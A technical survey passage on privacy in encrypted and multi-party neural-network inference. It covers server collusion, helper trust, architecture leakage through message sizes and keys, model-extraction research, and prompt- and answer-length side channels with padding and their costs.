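Checks that can catch a server altering protocol messages don't detect a server secretly copying its share to another server, because the copying changes nothing in the protocol. Dziembowski and colleagues explain that the party who shared the secret cannot detect this unless it can watch the channel the colluders used. Even then, it may be unable to prove anything to a judge.

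Their analysis weakens *Pura*'s argument about evidence. If server A sends B the number 20 as its share, B cannot prove that the number came from A, because B could have made it up. Signing the shares does not solve the problem, because A can remove the signature before sending its share. The servers can also run a secure multi-party computation on their shares and learn only what interests them, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, so that neither holds the other's share as evidence. An abstract posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) similarly notes that leaks of information are often impossible to detect, whereas participants in a blockchain can detect and punish active misbehaviour.

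Dziembowski and colleagues propose a secret-sharing scheme that lets a colluder betray the others. Recovering the secret early requires so many hash computations that colluders cannot feasibly do them inside a secure multi-party computation. At least one colluder therefore obtains proof of the collusion and can submit it to make the others lose a deposit. The scheme also protects honest shareholders from false accusations. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study such whistleblowing more generally, because financial incentives can make honesty assumptions hard to guarantee.

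Such schemes deter only colluders who distrust one another. They are mainly proposed for secrets that become public later, such as sealed bids, whereas a medical query should stay private indefinitely. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) traces leaked shares, but considers only coalitions below the recovery threshold. A larger coalition can recover the secret and leak that instead, which leaves nothing useful to trace. For example, if A and B recover the number 3 and sell it, the number itself contains no information about who sold it.

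### Why designers accept the assumption

The main reason to use several servers is efficiency. Servers that hold shares can add and multiply ordinary integers instead of large ciphertexts, and the client can send its shares and wait. Of the 62 systems Das and colleagues examined, six use several servers and six use helpers. They note that non-colluding helpers reduce the work in nonlinear layers, but warn that two systems with the same running time may offer different security if only one relies on a helper. For five of the 62, they attributed the reported improvement mainly to a change in the privacy or trust assumptions.

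An auditor can also check who owns the independent operators, who has administrator access, where the servers run, and whether the operators delete old shares, but cannot prove that two companies never exchanged shares. The servers in *Silent Guardians* do not need to communicate during a query, so an auditor could require the operators to block all connections between them. Extra traffic would be harder to notice in a protocol where servers constantly exchange messages.

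A client may still be able to trust the result when the servers collude, although it would lose its privacy. According to *Silent Guardians*, servers can jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof that prevents them from returning a wrong result undetected, even if all of them collude.

The assumption that the two servers do not collude is reasonable when their operators are separate in practice as well as on paper. Splitting data between two such operators protects a client better than giving one of them the plaintext, because an attacker has to compromise both to recover the data.

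### A helper that must not collude with anyone

*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds a helper, which has no input and receives no output, to a group of n parties. An attacker may either control up to n − 1 of the parties and make them deviate from the protocol in any way, or see everything a semi-honest helper sees, but not both. This threat model comes from an earlier protocol called Asterisk.

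For every hidden value x, the helper knows a random mask λ, and all the parties know m = x + λ. For example, working modulo 64, if x is 3 and λ is 44, then m is 47. Subtracting 44 is the same as adding 20, so this is equivalent to splitting 3 into the shares 20 and 47. The parties also hold authenticated shares of λ, which prevent them from changing values unnoticed.

The helper saves work because it knows the masks. Suppose the parties want to multiply 3 by a weight of 2, whose mask is 10 and whose masked value is 12. They compute

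47·12 − 47·10 − 12·44 + 10·44 = 6.

The parties know 47 and 12 but hold 10, 44 and the product 10·44 only as shares. The helper can calculate that product directly and distribute the shares. Without a helper, the parties would need a protocol with more computation or communication to prepare the shares.

This arrangement makes collusion with the helper especially dangerous. Every party knows the 47, so any party that learns the helper's 44 can recover 3. With ten parties, the protocol withstands nine malicious ones, but the helper and one semi-honest party can break it. If the parties are a client and a model owner, the helper can reveal the client's input to the owner or the weights to the client.

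Wang and colleagues suggest that the cloud company offering the service could act as the helper, and argue that this requires no more trust than people already place in cloud operators. But if the same company also hosts the model owner's machine, it may be able to read both the 47 on that machine and the 44 on the helper. The helper therefore has to be separate from the other parties and from the companies that host their machines.

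The model also provides fairness, because the helper releases the masks on the final output only after a check succeeds.

In two-party tests on small image networks, the online phase of Wang and colleagues' system was 2.3 to 6.8 times faster than that of two helper-free systems over a fast connection, and 1.3 to 5.6 times faster over a slow one. The researchers argue that the gain does not come solely from the weaker trust assumption. But their system also replaces ReLU with a polynomial, while the other two compute ReLU itself, so the comparison does not isolate the helper's effect. Their system also sent more data than the faster of the other two on AlexNet with CIFAR-10 images (21.98 megabytes compared with 2.30).

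### SONNI and the server that returns the weights

In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) consider a model owner that runs inference on a third-party server. The client encrypts its input and the model owner encrypts its weights, each with its own key. Multi-key homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on both, but decrypting the result requires both secret keys. The model owner partly decrypts the result, and the client completes the decryption.

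A client and server that collude cannot decrypt the weights because they lack the model owner's key, but the server can return the encrypted weights as if they were the answer. For the toy neuron, it sends encryptions of the weights 2 and −1 instead of an encryption of the output, 1. The model owner sees a ciphertext of the expected form and helps the client decrypt it. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. The owner cannot prevent it by reading the answer first, because that would violate the client's privacy.

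Their defence uses the fact that one ciphertext can hold a list of numbers in positions called slots. It works as follows:

1. The model owner adds secret test inputs in some slots and shuffles the slots, so the server does not know which ones contain tests.
2. When the result comes back, the owner multiplies every slot by a secret random number before helping the client decrypt it.
3. The client sends the owner a hash, a short fingerprint, of the masked test results.
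4. If the hash matches the one the owner expects, the owner reveals the random numbers and the client recovers its answer.

To smuggle out a weight, the server has to put it in a slot that contains no test. With d slots for the client and m for tests, the probability of stealing k weights without detection is at most

(d / (d + m))ᵏ,

plus the negligible probability of breaking the encryption or the hash. With two test slots out of 1,024, Sperling and Kulkarni put the chance of stealing all 32,768 weights of a small model at 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸.

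This result overstates the protection against partial theft. By the same formula, a server that steals one weight per query would get an average of 511 weights before its first failed check, or 31 with 32 test slots. A failed check also doesn't show whether the client or the server cheated, so a dishonest client could get an honest server banned.

The check can also expose the client's answer. A model owner that colludes with the server can make the answer appear in a test slot, so the client returns a hash of it. If the answer can only be yes or no, the owner can hash both possibilities and see which one matches. This contradicts Sperling and Kulkarni's assumption that the owner would have to break the hash function to learn the answer. The protocol also does not support moving values between slots, which some matrix multiplication methods require.

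### SLIP-SEC and partly exposed weights

Some model owners want to use cheap hardware they do not trust without giving it the complete model. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) analyses a protocol that keeps part of the weights on a trusted machine and puts the rest on an untrusted one. Both machines see the client's input and the final answer, so the protocol protects only the weights.

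The owner writes each weight matrix as W = T + U, keeps T on the trusted machine and gives U to the untrusted one. If the toy neuron is part of a hidden layer, its weights (2, −1) can be split into T = (3, 1) and U = (−1, −2). The trusted machine masks the layer's input (3, 5) with the random numbers (44, 7) and sends (47, 12). The untrusted machine multiplies this by U and returns −71, or 57 modulo 64. The trusted machine has already calculated that the mask contributes −58, or 6 modulo 64. It subtracts 6 to get 51, which represents −13, and adds its own result, 3·3 + 1·5 = 14. The sum is 1, the neuron's correct linear result.

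The masks hide the intermediate values, but U itself may help an attacker copy the model. Jain and colleagues therefore call a decomposition safe if having U gives an efficient attacker almost no advantage in copying the model. A model's risk is its average error on the task, and a copy is an ε-approximation if its risk is at most 1 + ε times the original's. The definition requires that whenever an efficient attacker can build an ε₁-approximation from U and queries to the full model, some efficient attacker can build an ε₂-approximation from queries alone, with ε₂ about equal to ε₁.

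A safe decomposition is easy to find if efficiency does not matter. The owner can choose U uniformly at random and set T = W − U. U is then a secret share and reveals nothing about W. But T is as large as W, so the trusted machine saves no work.

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size. The trusted machine keeps the few largest. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, keeping ten components takes about 82,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. However, U now depends heavily on W, so U is no longer automatically safe.

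SLIP-SEC's main theorem covers a multilayer perceptron, a network that alternates matrix multiplications with nonlinear functions. By this theorem, the protocol is correct and a semi-honest untrusted machine learns nothing from the messages beyond the input, the answer and U. The simulator replaces the masked values with random numbers, so the proof needs no assumption about the attacker's computing power. The theorem does not directly cover a language model's attention layers, which multiply hidden values by one another, but *SLIP* gives a separate protocol for them.

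A malicious machine could add values to its replies to try to cancel the nonlinear functions, much as the client does in the MUSE attack. A second protocol checks each reply against k random combinations that the trusted machine prepared in advance. If the network has L layers and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the probability of accepting a wrong result is at most L/pᵏ. For 32 layers, a 31-bit prime and one combination per layer, this is about one in 67 million.

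Neither theorem proves that a particular decomposition is safe. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that all language models have a safe decomposition, and say their cryptography reduces the problem to this question. Withholding only the largest component is not enough, because the untrusted machine can recover it with a few queries and by solving linear equations. In their experiments, removing fewer than ten components from certain layers made language models almost useless. Further training on public data restored some of the lost ability in one model, though less when the owner exposed less of the model. Like the experiments of Rizomiliotis and colleagues, these tests cover only particular attacks.

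*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) shows why the exposed weights need separate scrutiny. It breaks ArrowCloak, a different scheme that exposes disguised weights. The attack uses those weights, the architecture and the public model the owner started from, and needs no queries to the protected model. An owner who adapts a public model could face a related risk with SLIP, since an attacker could try to fill in the missing components with those of the public model.

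The masks must also be fresh for every query. The trusted machine has to do a full multiplication by U to prepare the correction for each mask, though it can do this in advance. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, examined related systems that save this work by combining a small, fixed set of masks inside a secure enclave. Fresh masks increased the wait for the first token from 3.61 to 187 seconds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. But with ten reusable masks, an attacker could learn the pattern common to all their combinations, filter it out and recover one layer's secrets in about six minutes. Saini and colleagues did not attack SLIP, but SLIP-SEC's proof would not cover a version that reused masks this way.

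## What the client learns about the model's architecture

Most security proofs for private inference treat the architecture as public by including it in the leakage L. The simulator needs the architecture to produce the right number of messages of the right sizes, since both depend on the network's layers in most protocols. Mann and colleagues found that practically every system is meant to protect the input, the result and the weights, but only some are meant to protect the architecture.

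### Why interactive protocols reveal the layers

In a hybrid protocol, the parties exchange messages at every layer, so the client can estimate the model's depth by counting rounds. The client also takes part in the nonlinear steps, so it has to know how many hidden numbers each step involves and which function to apply.

*OptiPrime*, from September 2026, states the usual convention that both parties are semi-honest, the input and the weights are private, and the architecture and the dimensions of each layer's data are public. Its optimisations add no messages, rounds or secret-dependent steps, so the paper argues that the guarantees of earlier hybrid protocols carry over.

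The traffic closely reflects these dimensions. One layer of the image network ResNet-18 produces 256 channels, each a 14 × 14 grid of numbers. Under Cheetah, the protocol that *OptiPrime* improves on, the server returns one ciphertext per channel, so the client could count the channels by counting the ciphertexts. *OptiPrime* packs 32 channels into each ciphertext and returns eight. Eight ciphertexts could hold between 225 and 256 channels, but the client still needs the exact number to unpack them.

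Some designs make more information public. In *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023), both parties also know the mean and standard deviation of the training set, which describe the data rather than the architecture. In *PINFER* (2019), the client itself decrypts each layer's weighted sums and applies the nonlinear activation function. The server can hide this function by approximating it with a polynomial, which the client evaluates through a further protocol without learning the polynomial.

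Other designs reveal less. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) reveals the number of layers and the size of each, but hides whether a layer is fully connected or convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. *GAZELLE* also hides the kernel's size and its stride, the distance it moves at each step. It can hide these details because the server computes the whole linear layer by itself under encryption, so the client sees only how many numbers go in and come out. The paper's ideal functionality specifies which details are revealed and which are hidden. *CrypTFlow2* (2020) describes a homomorphic version that hides the same details as *GAZELLE*, more than tools based on oblivious transfer hide but less than fully homomorphic ones do.

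*C2PI* (2023) hides the architecture of the later layers by having the server run them in plaintext. The server then sees the values that enter those layers, so the client's privacy depends on an assumption that experiments can support but not prove, namely that attackers cannot reconstruct the input from those values.

### What the design choices reveal

Depth, width and similar design choices are called hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the weights, which are learned during training. The table shows what a competitor could learn from each hyperparameter and how it could help someone trying to extract the weights.

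| Hyperparameter | What a competitor learns | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | How many layers the task seems to need | Shows how many layers to extract |
| Width | The number of weights and the approximate running cost | Shows how many neurons to look for in each layer |
| Kernel size | How much of an image each filter covers | Gives the number of unknowns, such as 9 or 25 per channel |
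| Activation type | A choice that affects accuracy and speed | Shows which attacks apply, such as those that cancel a ReLU |
| Sparsity (the share of weights that are zero) | How far the owner has trimmed the model | Leaves fewer weights to find if the positions of the zeros are known |
| Quantization (the number of bits per weight) | How cheaply the model can run | Lets the attacker round estimates to the few allowed values |

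Hybrid protocols usually reveal the model's depth, width and activation type to the client. Sparsity can stay hidden if the server handles the zeros privately and its response time does not reveal them. The shared modulus limits the size of the numbers, so it can reveal something about the quantization.

### Reading layer widths from message sizes

Suppose a client sends a 784-pixel image to a fully connected network, and the protocol uses 4 bytes for each share. After the linear layers, the client receives messages of 2,048, 1,024, 256 and 40 bytes. Dividing by 4 gives widths of 512, 256, 64 and 10. The client can then calculate the number of weights, leaving out biases:

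784·512 + 512·256 + 256·64 + 64·10 = 549,504.

Other protocols need a different divisor. With Beaver triples, for example, each party sends two masked values per multiplication, so the divisor is 8 bytes if each value takes 4. If each ciphertext holds many values, the client can infer only a range for the number of values unless it also knows how they are packed.

The model owner can hide the widths of the two narrower hidden layers by padding them to 512. The extra neurons have weights of zero and output zero, so the answer does not change. All three hidden layers then produce messages of 2,048 bytes. The client still learns the depth, the output size and the greatest width. If the owner pads every hidden layer to 600 instead, the client learns only that the greatest width is at most 600, though it still learns the depth and the output size.

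Padding to 512 raises the number of weights to 930,816, so the linear layers take about 1.7 times as many multiplications. The number of ReLUs rises from 832 to 1,536, which matters more in protocols where the nonlinear steps take most of the time. The server cannot skip the extra ReLUs, because the client would notice the missing messages.

The owner can hide the depth by adding layers that copy their input. A ReLU leaves these copies unchanged because the previous ReLU has already removed any negative numbers. Padding the example to ten hidden layers of 512 neurons would bring the total to 2,765,824 weights, about five times the original number. Juvekar and colleagues mention both kinds of padding as options that require more computation.

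The overhead of padding depends on how much the layers differ in size. In ResNet-18, the first convolutional layer produces 802,816 numbers for a standard image and the last produces 25,088, so padding the last to match the first would make its output 32 times larger. In a standard transformer, the main layers already have the same width, so the owner would need padding mainly to hide the number of layers.

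### When the client exchanges only ciphertexts

In a non-interactive protocol, the server runs all the layers without contacting the client, so the number of rounds does not depend on the network's depth. The client may learn little beyond the input and output sizes, but the encryption parameters, the evaluation keys and the response time can reveal more.

*HE-MAN* (Nocker, Drexel and colleagues, 2023) chooses encryption parameters to suit the model and sends them to the client. In its CKKS version, these reveal the maximum number of successive multiplications and the range of the intermediate values. Each multiplication uses up part of the ciphertext modulus, so a deeper computation needs a longer modulus. At 128-bit security, ciphertexts with 16,384 coefficients allow a modulus of up to 438 bits. If the scheme reserves 120 bits and each multiplication uses 40, the rest is enough for seven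 successive multiplications. The next smaller size allows 218 bits, enough for two. Since HE-MAN picks the smallest size that works, the client can infer that the network needs between three and seven successive multiplications, and the exact length of the modulus narrows this range further. With bootstrapping, the upper limit no longer applies.

HE-MAN's other version, built on the Concrete library, reveals the range of input values in a calibration dataset. Nocker and colleagues do not consider this sensitive, but they suggest using the training set for calibration, so the range may reveal something about the training data.

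Evaluation keys can reveal the structure in more detail. The server needs a separate rotation key for each distance by which it moves values within a ciphertext, and the client has to create these keys because they depend on its secret key. Suppose a ciphertext stores an image row by row, with 32 pixels per row. To apply a 3 × 3 kernel, the server can line up each pixel with its neighbours by rotating the ciphertext by 1, 31, 32 and 33 places in both directions. A client asked for exactly these keys could work out the kernel size, because a 5 × 5 kernel would also require rotations such as 2 and 64. FHEON can generate keys this way, using a preprocessing mode described by Njungle and colleagues that analyses the whole network and collects every rotation distance and bootstrapping setting it needs.

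A generic set of keys avoids this leak. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation Key Reduction for Client-Server Systems of Deep Neural Network*, found that a standard ResNet-18 needs 617 rotation keys under CKKS, and let the server derive them from a small set sent by the client. They did this to reduce communication, but if every client sends the same small set whatever the model, the keys also reveal nothing about its layers.

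Response time gives a rougher estimate, because it also depends on the server's hardware and workload. The server can hide differences between models by always answering after a fixed delay, but then every client has to wait as long as the slowest model takes. (Quantities that vary with the input, such as prompt length, are a separate problem.)

### What HE-LRM's client knows

*HE-LRM* (Mahajan, Garimella and colleagues, 2025) specifies what the client knows in a system for encrypted recommendations, such as predicting whether someone will click on an advertisement. For each categorical input, such as a city, the model looks up a row of numbers in an embedding table. Other layers then combine these rows with the numerical inputs.

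The client knows how many numerical inputs there are and how many rows each table has. It does not know the number of columns, the contents of the tables, the method for combining the rows, or the parameters of the other layers. Mahajan and colleagues assume semi-honest parties.

The client needs the row counts because it encrypts each choice as a list with a 1 in the chosen position and zeros elsewhere. For the largest models, these lists would fill more than a thousand ciphertexts, so HE-LRM splits large tables into smaller ones. For example, a table with 16 rows becomes two tables with four rows each. To choose row 14, the client writes 14 in base 4 as 32 and encrypts one short list for each digit. The client therefore also learns how the model owner compressed the tables.

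Response time could reveal some of what the client is not supposed to know. Multiplying rows together takes more encrypted computation than placing them side by side, so a client that knew the server's hardware might be able to tell how the model combines them.

Mahajan and colleagues criticise earlier designs that give the client the embedding tables or reveal correlations between their rows. The criticism is sound for proprietary models, because the tables are trained weights, and treating them as public architecture would give away part of the model.

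### Universal circuits

Secure multi-party computation normally assumes that every party knows the function. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) describes the harder problem of private function evaluation, in which one party holds the function and the others must learn nothing about it except the result.

The general solution is a universal circuit, a public circuit U that can imitate any circuit C up to a given size. It takes a description of C and the input x, and computes U(C, x) = C(x). The parties evaluate U with an ordinary protocol, and the model owner enters the description of C as a private input, so the client learns nothing about the architecture except the maximum size.

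A gate with two input bits has four possible input pairs, so four output bits describe it completely. A universal gate takes these four bits as secret inputs and uses the two data bits to select one of them. The bits 0, 0, 0, 1 make it an AND gate, and 0, 1, 1, 1 make it an OR gate. Selecting one of four bits takes three two-way selectors, each with at least one AND gate, so this construction uses at least three AND gates to imitate one gate.

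The circuit also has to hide which gates connect to each other, so it needs switches that can send any gate's output to any later gate. *TETRIS* (2024) cites a construction by Valiant whose size grows in proportion to n log n for a circuit of n gates, the best possible growth rate for universal circuits. A network with a billion multiplications, at roughly a thousand gates each, has about a trillion gates, so the logarithm (to base 2) alone multiplies the size by about 40. The parties also can't use the efficient methods for multiplying whole matrices, because they now work on single bits. *TETRIS* mentions an alternative by Katz and Malka whose complexity grows only linearly, but it is secure only against semi-honest parties.

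Neural networks rarely need such generality. A padded network can imitate any network of the same type that fits within its depth and width, and it keeps the efficient matrix operations. With homomorphic encryption, the server can also run a function that only it knows.

### Is the architecture worth hiding?

Even if a protocol hides the architecture, the model's answers may reveal it. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, extract fully connected ReLU networks one layer at a time. They guess each layer's width, starting at one neuron and counting up, and run part of a weight-extraction attack for each guess. In one test, they look for pairs of inputs that give equal outputs only when the guess is right. For the first hidden layer of a digit-recognition network, the difference between the outputs stayed above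 0.002 for every guess below 64 and dropped to about five trillionths at 64, the correct width. Extracting the whole network, which had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, took 44 minutes.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) do the same for convolutional networks in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. The weight patterns they recover are nonzero only where a kernel touches the image, so a 3 × 3 block of nonzero numbers indicates a 3 × 3 kernel, and the spacing between blocks reveals the stride. The attack works with raw scores or with class labels alone. On one small network with raw scores, finding the architecture used about 214,000 of the roughly 1.5 million queries that extracting the weights required anyway.

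Shen and colleagues conclude that hiding the architecture is not a promising way to protect a model. Their evidence supports this for small networks that return precise scores, but neither paper tests transformers or networks close to the size of current language models.

For open-weight models, hiding the architecture has little value because the developer has published it along with the weights. A service might still want to hide which model it uses, or to protect weights it has trained further. Hiding the architecture matters more for proprietary models, especially those with an unusual design. The depth and width reveal the approximate number of weights and therefore the approximate running cost. A competitor could use this to estimate the owner's profit margin, but would still have to train its own model.

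The weights should stay secret even if the architecture becomes known. If a proof includes the architecture in L, its guarantee for the weights still holds after a former employee describes the network's design to a competitor.

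## What prompt length, answer length and data-dependent steps reveal

The server can also learn something about the client's input, because encryption hides the numbers in a computation but not the amount of computation. The server can see how long a prompt is, how long the answer takes and which steps it runs.

### Why the server needs public sizes

A server that holds only ciphertexts cannot follow an instruction such as "if this score is the largest, choose this word", because it cannot read the scores. In the text generation described in *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025), the model instead produces an encrypted approximation of its choice, and the user decrypts it and takes the largest entry.

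The server has to run a list of operations fixed in advance, and that list depends on the size of the data. A transformer's attention step combines each token with the tokens before it, so the server needs to know the number of tokens, or at least an upper limit.

*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, October 2026) describes a system that generates a whole answer under encryption. The client sends one encrypted prompt and goes offline. At each step, the server computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and zeros for all others, then uses it to look up that token's embedding. The server processes the entire vocabulary every time, so the work does not depend on which token is chosen.

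The server also has to bootstrap a ciphertext whenever too few multiplications are left for the next stage. The number of bootstraps depends only on the architecture, the data layout, the length of the text and the current step. For nanoGPT, a small test model, processing a prompt of n tokens without optimisations takes

96n + 644

bootstraps when the run reserves two ciphertexts for the text. A 32-token prompt takes 3,716, whatever it says. One bootstrap takes about 0.37 seconds, so each extra token adds about 35 seconds, and the running time alone would reveal the length.

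Kanpak and Unat ran three different prompts of the same length and counted the same number of bootstraps for all three at each of the eight steps. The running times differed by at most 1.8%, within the normal variation between repeated runs.

The leakage function contains the architecture, the data layout, the prompt length, the number of tokens to generate and everything that follows from these. The security proof does not cover timing, request arrival times, or retries that depend on a decrypted answer.

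### Prompt length

Length is usually a weak clue to the content of free text, but a much stronger one when the server can guess the possible prompts. Suppose a clinic sends one of 20 standard forms, each with a different number of tokens. The server can identify the form from its length, although the length carries only about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20). If that form is for HIV tests, the server has learnt something sensitive without decrypting anything.

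### Who sees the end of the answer

A language model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-text token. An ordinary provider's software stops generating when it detects this token. A server that generates text under encryption cannot detect it, so something else must determine when generation stops.

In Kanpak and Unat's system, the client's request specifies how many tokens to generate. The server keeps generating past the end-of-text token, and the client discards the surplus after decryption. The server learns the requested number but not the length of the real answer. This number can still be a clue if the client adapts it to the question, for example by requesting five tokens for a yes-or-no question and 300 for a summary.

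Alternatively, the client can decrypt the scores at every step, choose the token itself and send it back encrypted. The client stops when it sees the end-of-text token, which reveals the exact length of the answer to the server. Kanpak and Unat calculate that this would save only 2.2% of the server's time per token on GPT-2 small and keep the client online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens.

The exact length of an answer can reveal the answer. If a medical model replies either "Yes" or "No, the scan shows no sign of pneumonia", the number of tokens reveals the diagnosis. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) mentions earlier research that used the number of output tokens to infer the target language of a translation or the class chosen by a classifier.

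### Streaming and what an eavesdropper can infer

Many services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Bel-0, the encrypted model that De Poorter announced, does this too. Belfort, which built Bel-0, says in *Current limitations* that a request adds about 0.5 megabytes of traffic and that streaming a 100-token answer raises this to about 1.4 megabytes. Each token therefore adds roughly 9 kilobytes, so someone watching the connection could estimate the length of the answer without any key.

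McDonald and Bar Or showed how much information streaming can reveal in ordinary services protected by TLS. Their attacker is an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, who records the size and timing of encrypted messages but cannot decrypt them. The attacker tries to tell whether a user is asking about a particular topic, in this case the legality of money laundering.

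The researchers wrote 100 versions of that question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times. With 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora added, this came to as many as 21,716 queries to each of 28 commercial models. They then trained three types of classifier to recognise the topic from the traffic, and tested them on versions of the question that were not in the training data.

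McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. The best score for each model ranged from 71.2% to 100%. They write that 17 models scored above 98%, but in their detailed results only 13 reached 98% and 17 were above 97%.

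Message sizes revealed the most. Classifiers that used only sizes typically scored 93 to 97%, compared with about 70 to 72% for those that used only timing.

In a realistic setting, very few conversations are about the target topic. McDonald and Bar Or extrapolated their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 models, they estimated that an attacker could find 5 to 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms. The attack may be less precise in practice, because their test set was much smaller and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 could easily have gone unnoticed.

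McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, which helped only partly on GPT-4o mini. Adding random text to each message lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and inserting fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Fake messages also doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text to streamed answers.

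Message sizes reveal much less under encrypted inference than under TLS. A TLS message is as long as its contents plus a constant, so a message with one token reveals how many characters that token has. Homomorphic ciphertexts with the same parameters all have the same size, so an observer can't tell "no" from "pneumonia" by size. The observer can still count the messages, and the size-only classifiers could use that count too.

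Timing reveals less under encrypted inference than in ordinary services. Ordinary services use techniques that produce predictable tokens faster, so the gaps between messages depend on the text. When encrypted inference follows a fixed schedule, the gaps mostly reflect the server's workload, but the total time still indicates the number of tokens. McDonald and Bar Or did not test encrypted inference, so their scores do not measure how well an attacker would do with only this information. The server can count the tokens directly as it produces them.

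### What padding costs

The client can hide a text's length by padding it with filler up to a standard size. Bel-0 accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, so an exact length reveals at most log₂ 128 = 7 bits. If clients round up to 32, 64, 96 or 128 tokens, the server sees one of four lengths and learns at most 2 bits. The model also has to ignore the filler, for example by using an encrypted list that marks the real tokens.

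These figures are upper limits on the average leakage. If nearly all prompts fall into the same class, the class usually reveals much less than 2 bits, though an unusually long prompt still stands out.

The prompt and the answer together can have up to 513 tokens, which leaves 385 for the answer after a prompt of 128. At 1.7 tokens per second, and leaving out the time needed to process the prompt, a 40-token answer has these costs:

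| Permitted answer lengths | Most the length can reveal | Server time for a 40-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any from 1 to 385 | 8.6 bits | 24 seconds |
| 48, 96, 192 or 385 | 2 bits | 28 seconds |
| Always 385 | Nothing | 226 seconds |

In this example, padding answers to one of four length classes removes most of the leak and adds four seconds, though a 193-token answer would take twice as long as without padding. Padding every answer to 385 tokens hides the length completely, but a short answer then takes more than nine times as much server time.

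With streaming, the user does not have to wait for the filler. The client can show the complete answer after 24 seconds while the server continues. But the client must not cancel the run or send a follow-up question as soon as the real answer ends, because that would reveal to the server when it ended.

Padding can also follow the layout of the ciphertexts. In Kanpak and Unat's version of GPT-2 small, one ciphertext holds 16 token positions. With stored results from earlier steps, generating a token takes the same number of bootstraps until the text needs another ciphertext. Padding a 40-token prompt to 47 tokens therefore lengthens prompt processing but adds no bootstraps to the next generated token, because the prompt and that token still fit in three ciphertexts. If the prompt were padded to 48 tokens, the generated token would need a fourth ciphertext.

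### Early exit

Padding does not help if the server skips some computation depending on the content. For example, a multi-exit network can give a preliminary answer at several depths. Easy inputs stop at an early exit to save time, while harder ones continue.

In the encrypted version, the client decrypts the preliminary answer, checks its confidence, and tells the server to stop or continue, so the server learns which exit the client used. *FHE-MENNs* (Folkerts and Tsoutsos, 2024) presents an attack called TorMENNt that uses this information to guess what an encrypted image shows.

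The server owns the network, so it can run its own labelled images and record how often each class leaves at each exit. In one network, about 80% of planes left at the first exit, compared with about 30% of trucks. If an encrypted image is equally likely to be either and leaves at the first exit, the chance that it is a plane is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%.

Folkerts and Tsoutsos used 70% of their test images to build this table and drew the simulated client's images from a separate set. They tested single images and batches of images from the same class. The images came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows how often the attacker guessed the right class.

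| Network and dataset | Random guess | Single image | Batch from one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 23.5% | 47.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 15.8% | 45.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 18.7% | 67.3% |
| VGG, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 1.35% | 6.79% |
| ResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 1.58% | 7.53% |

A choice among five exits reveals at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per image, which is not enough to identify one of ten classes reliably. The batch results are more worrying, but they assume that a client sends 20 to 100 images of the same kind, as a camera that watches one place might.

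One defence adjusts the exits so that every class leaves at the same rate. This lowered BinaryNet's accuracy from 59.3% to 52.4%, and VGG's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 56.2% to 46.1%. It also hides only the class, so the exits could still reveal other properties, such as an image's brightness.

Choosing the exit before seeing any results, and independently of the image, leaks nothing about the image. The client can also shuffle a batch and stop a fixed number of images at each exit, starting with those whose results are most certain. For example, with three images and three exits, one image always leaves at each exit. The server can see which ciphertext left first but does not know which of the original images it contains. Running every image through the whole network is safest but saves no time.

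### Token pruning

Transformers spend a lot of time on tokens that hardly affect the answer. For example, the words "movie" and "great" may be almost enough to classify a film review as positive. *CipherPrune* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) removes unimportant tokens layer by layer in a hybrid protocol and uses simpler approximations for the less important tokens that remain. Together, these changes made inference about 6.1 times faster than BOLT, an earlier system, for 128 tokens and 10.6 times faster for 512.

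The two parties use secret shares to compute a score for each token and compare it with a threshold. The simplest method would reveal which positions to delete. Zhang and colleagues add a protocol that hides the positions, but both parties still learn how many tokens remain. Zhang and colleagues argue that this number does not compromise the client's data.

This argument is not convincing, because the count depends on the prompt's content. Zhang and colleagues observe that some inputs contain more redundant words than others, which is why they do not delete a fixed share. Two prompts of 128 tokens can therefore produce different counts, and the server can tell them apart. The server also gets a new count each time the protocol prunes. Over 12 rounds of pruning, the sequence of counts can carry at most about 56 bits, compared with 7 for the prompt length. Real prompts would reveal far less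 than this limit, but the leakage is no longer confined to the prompt length.

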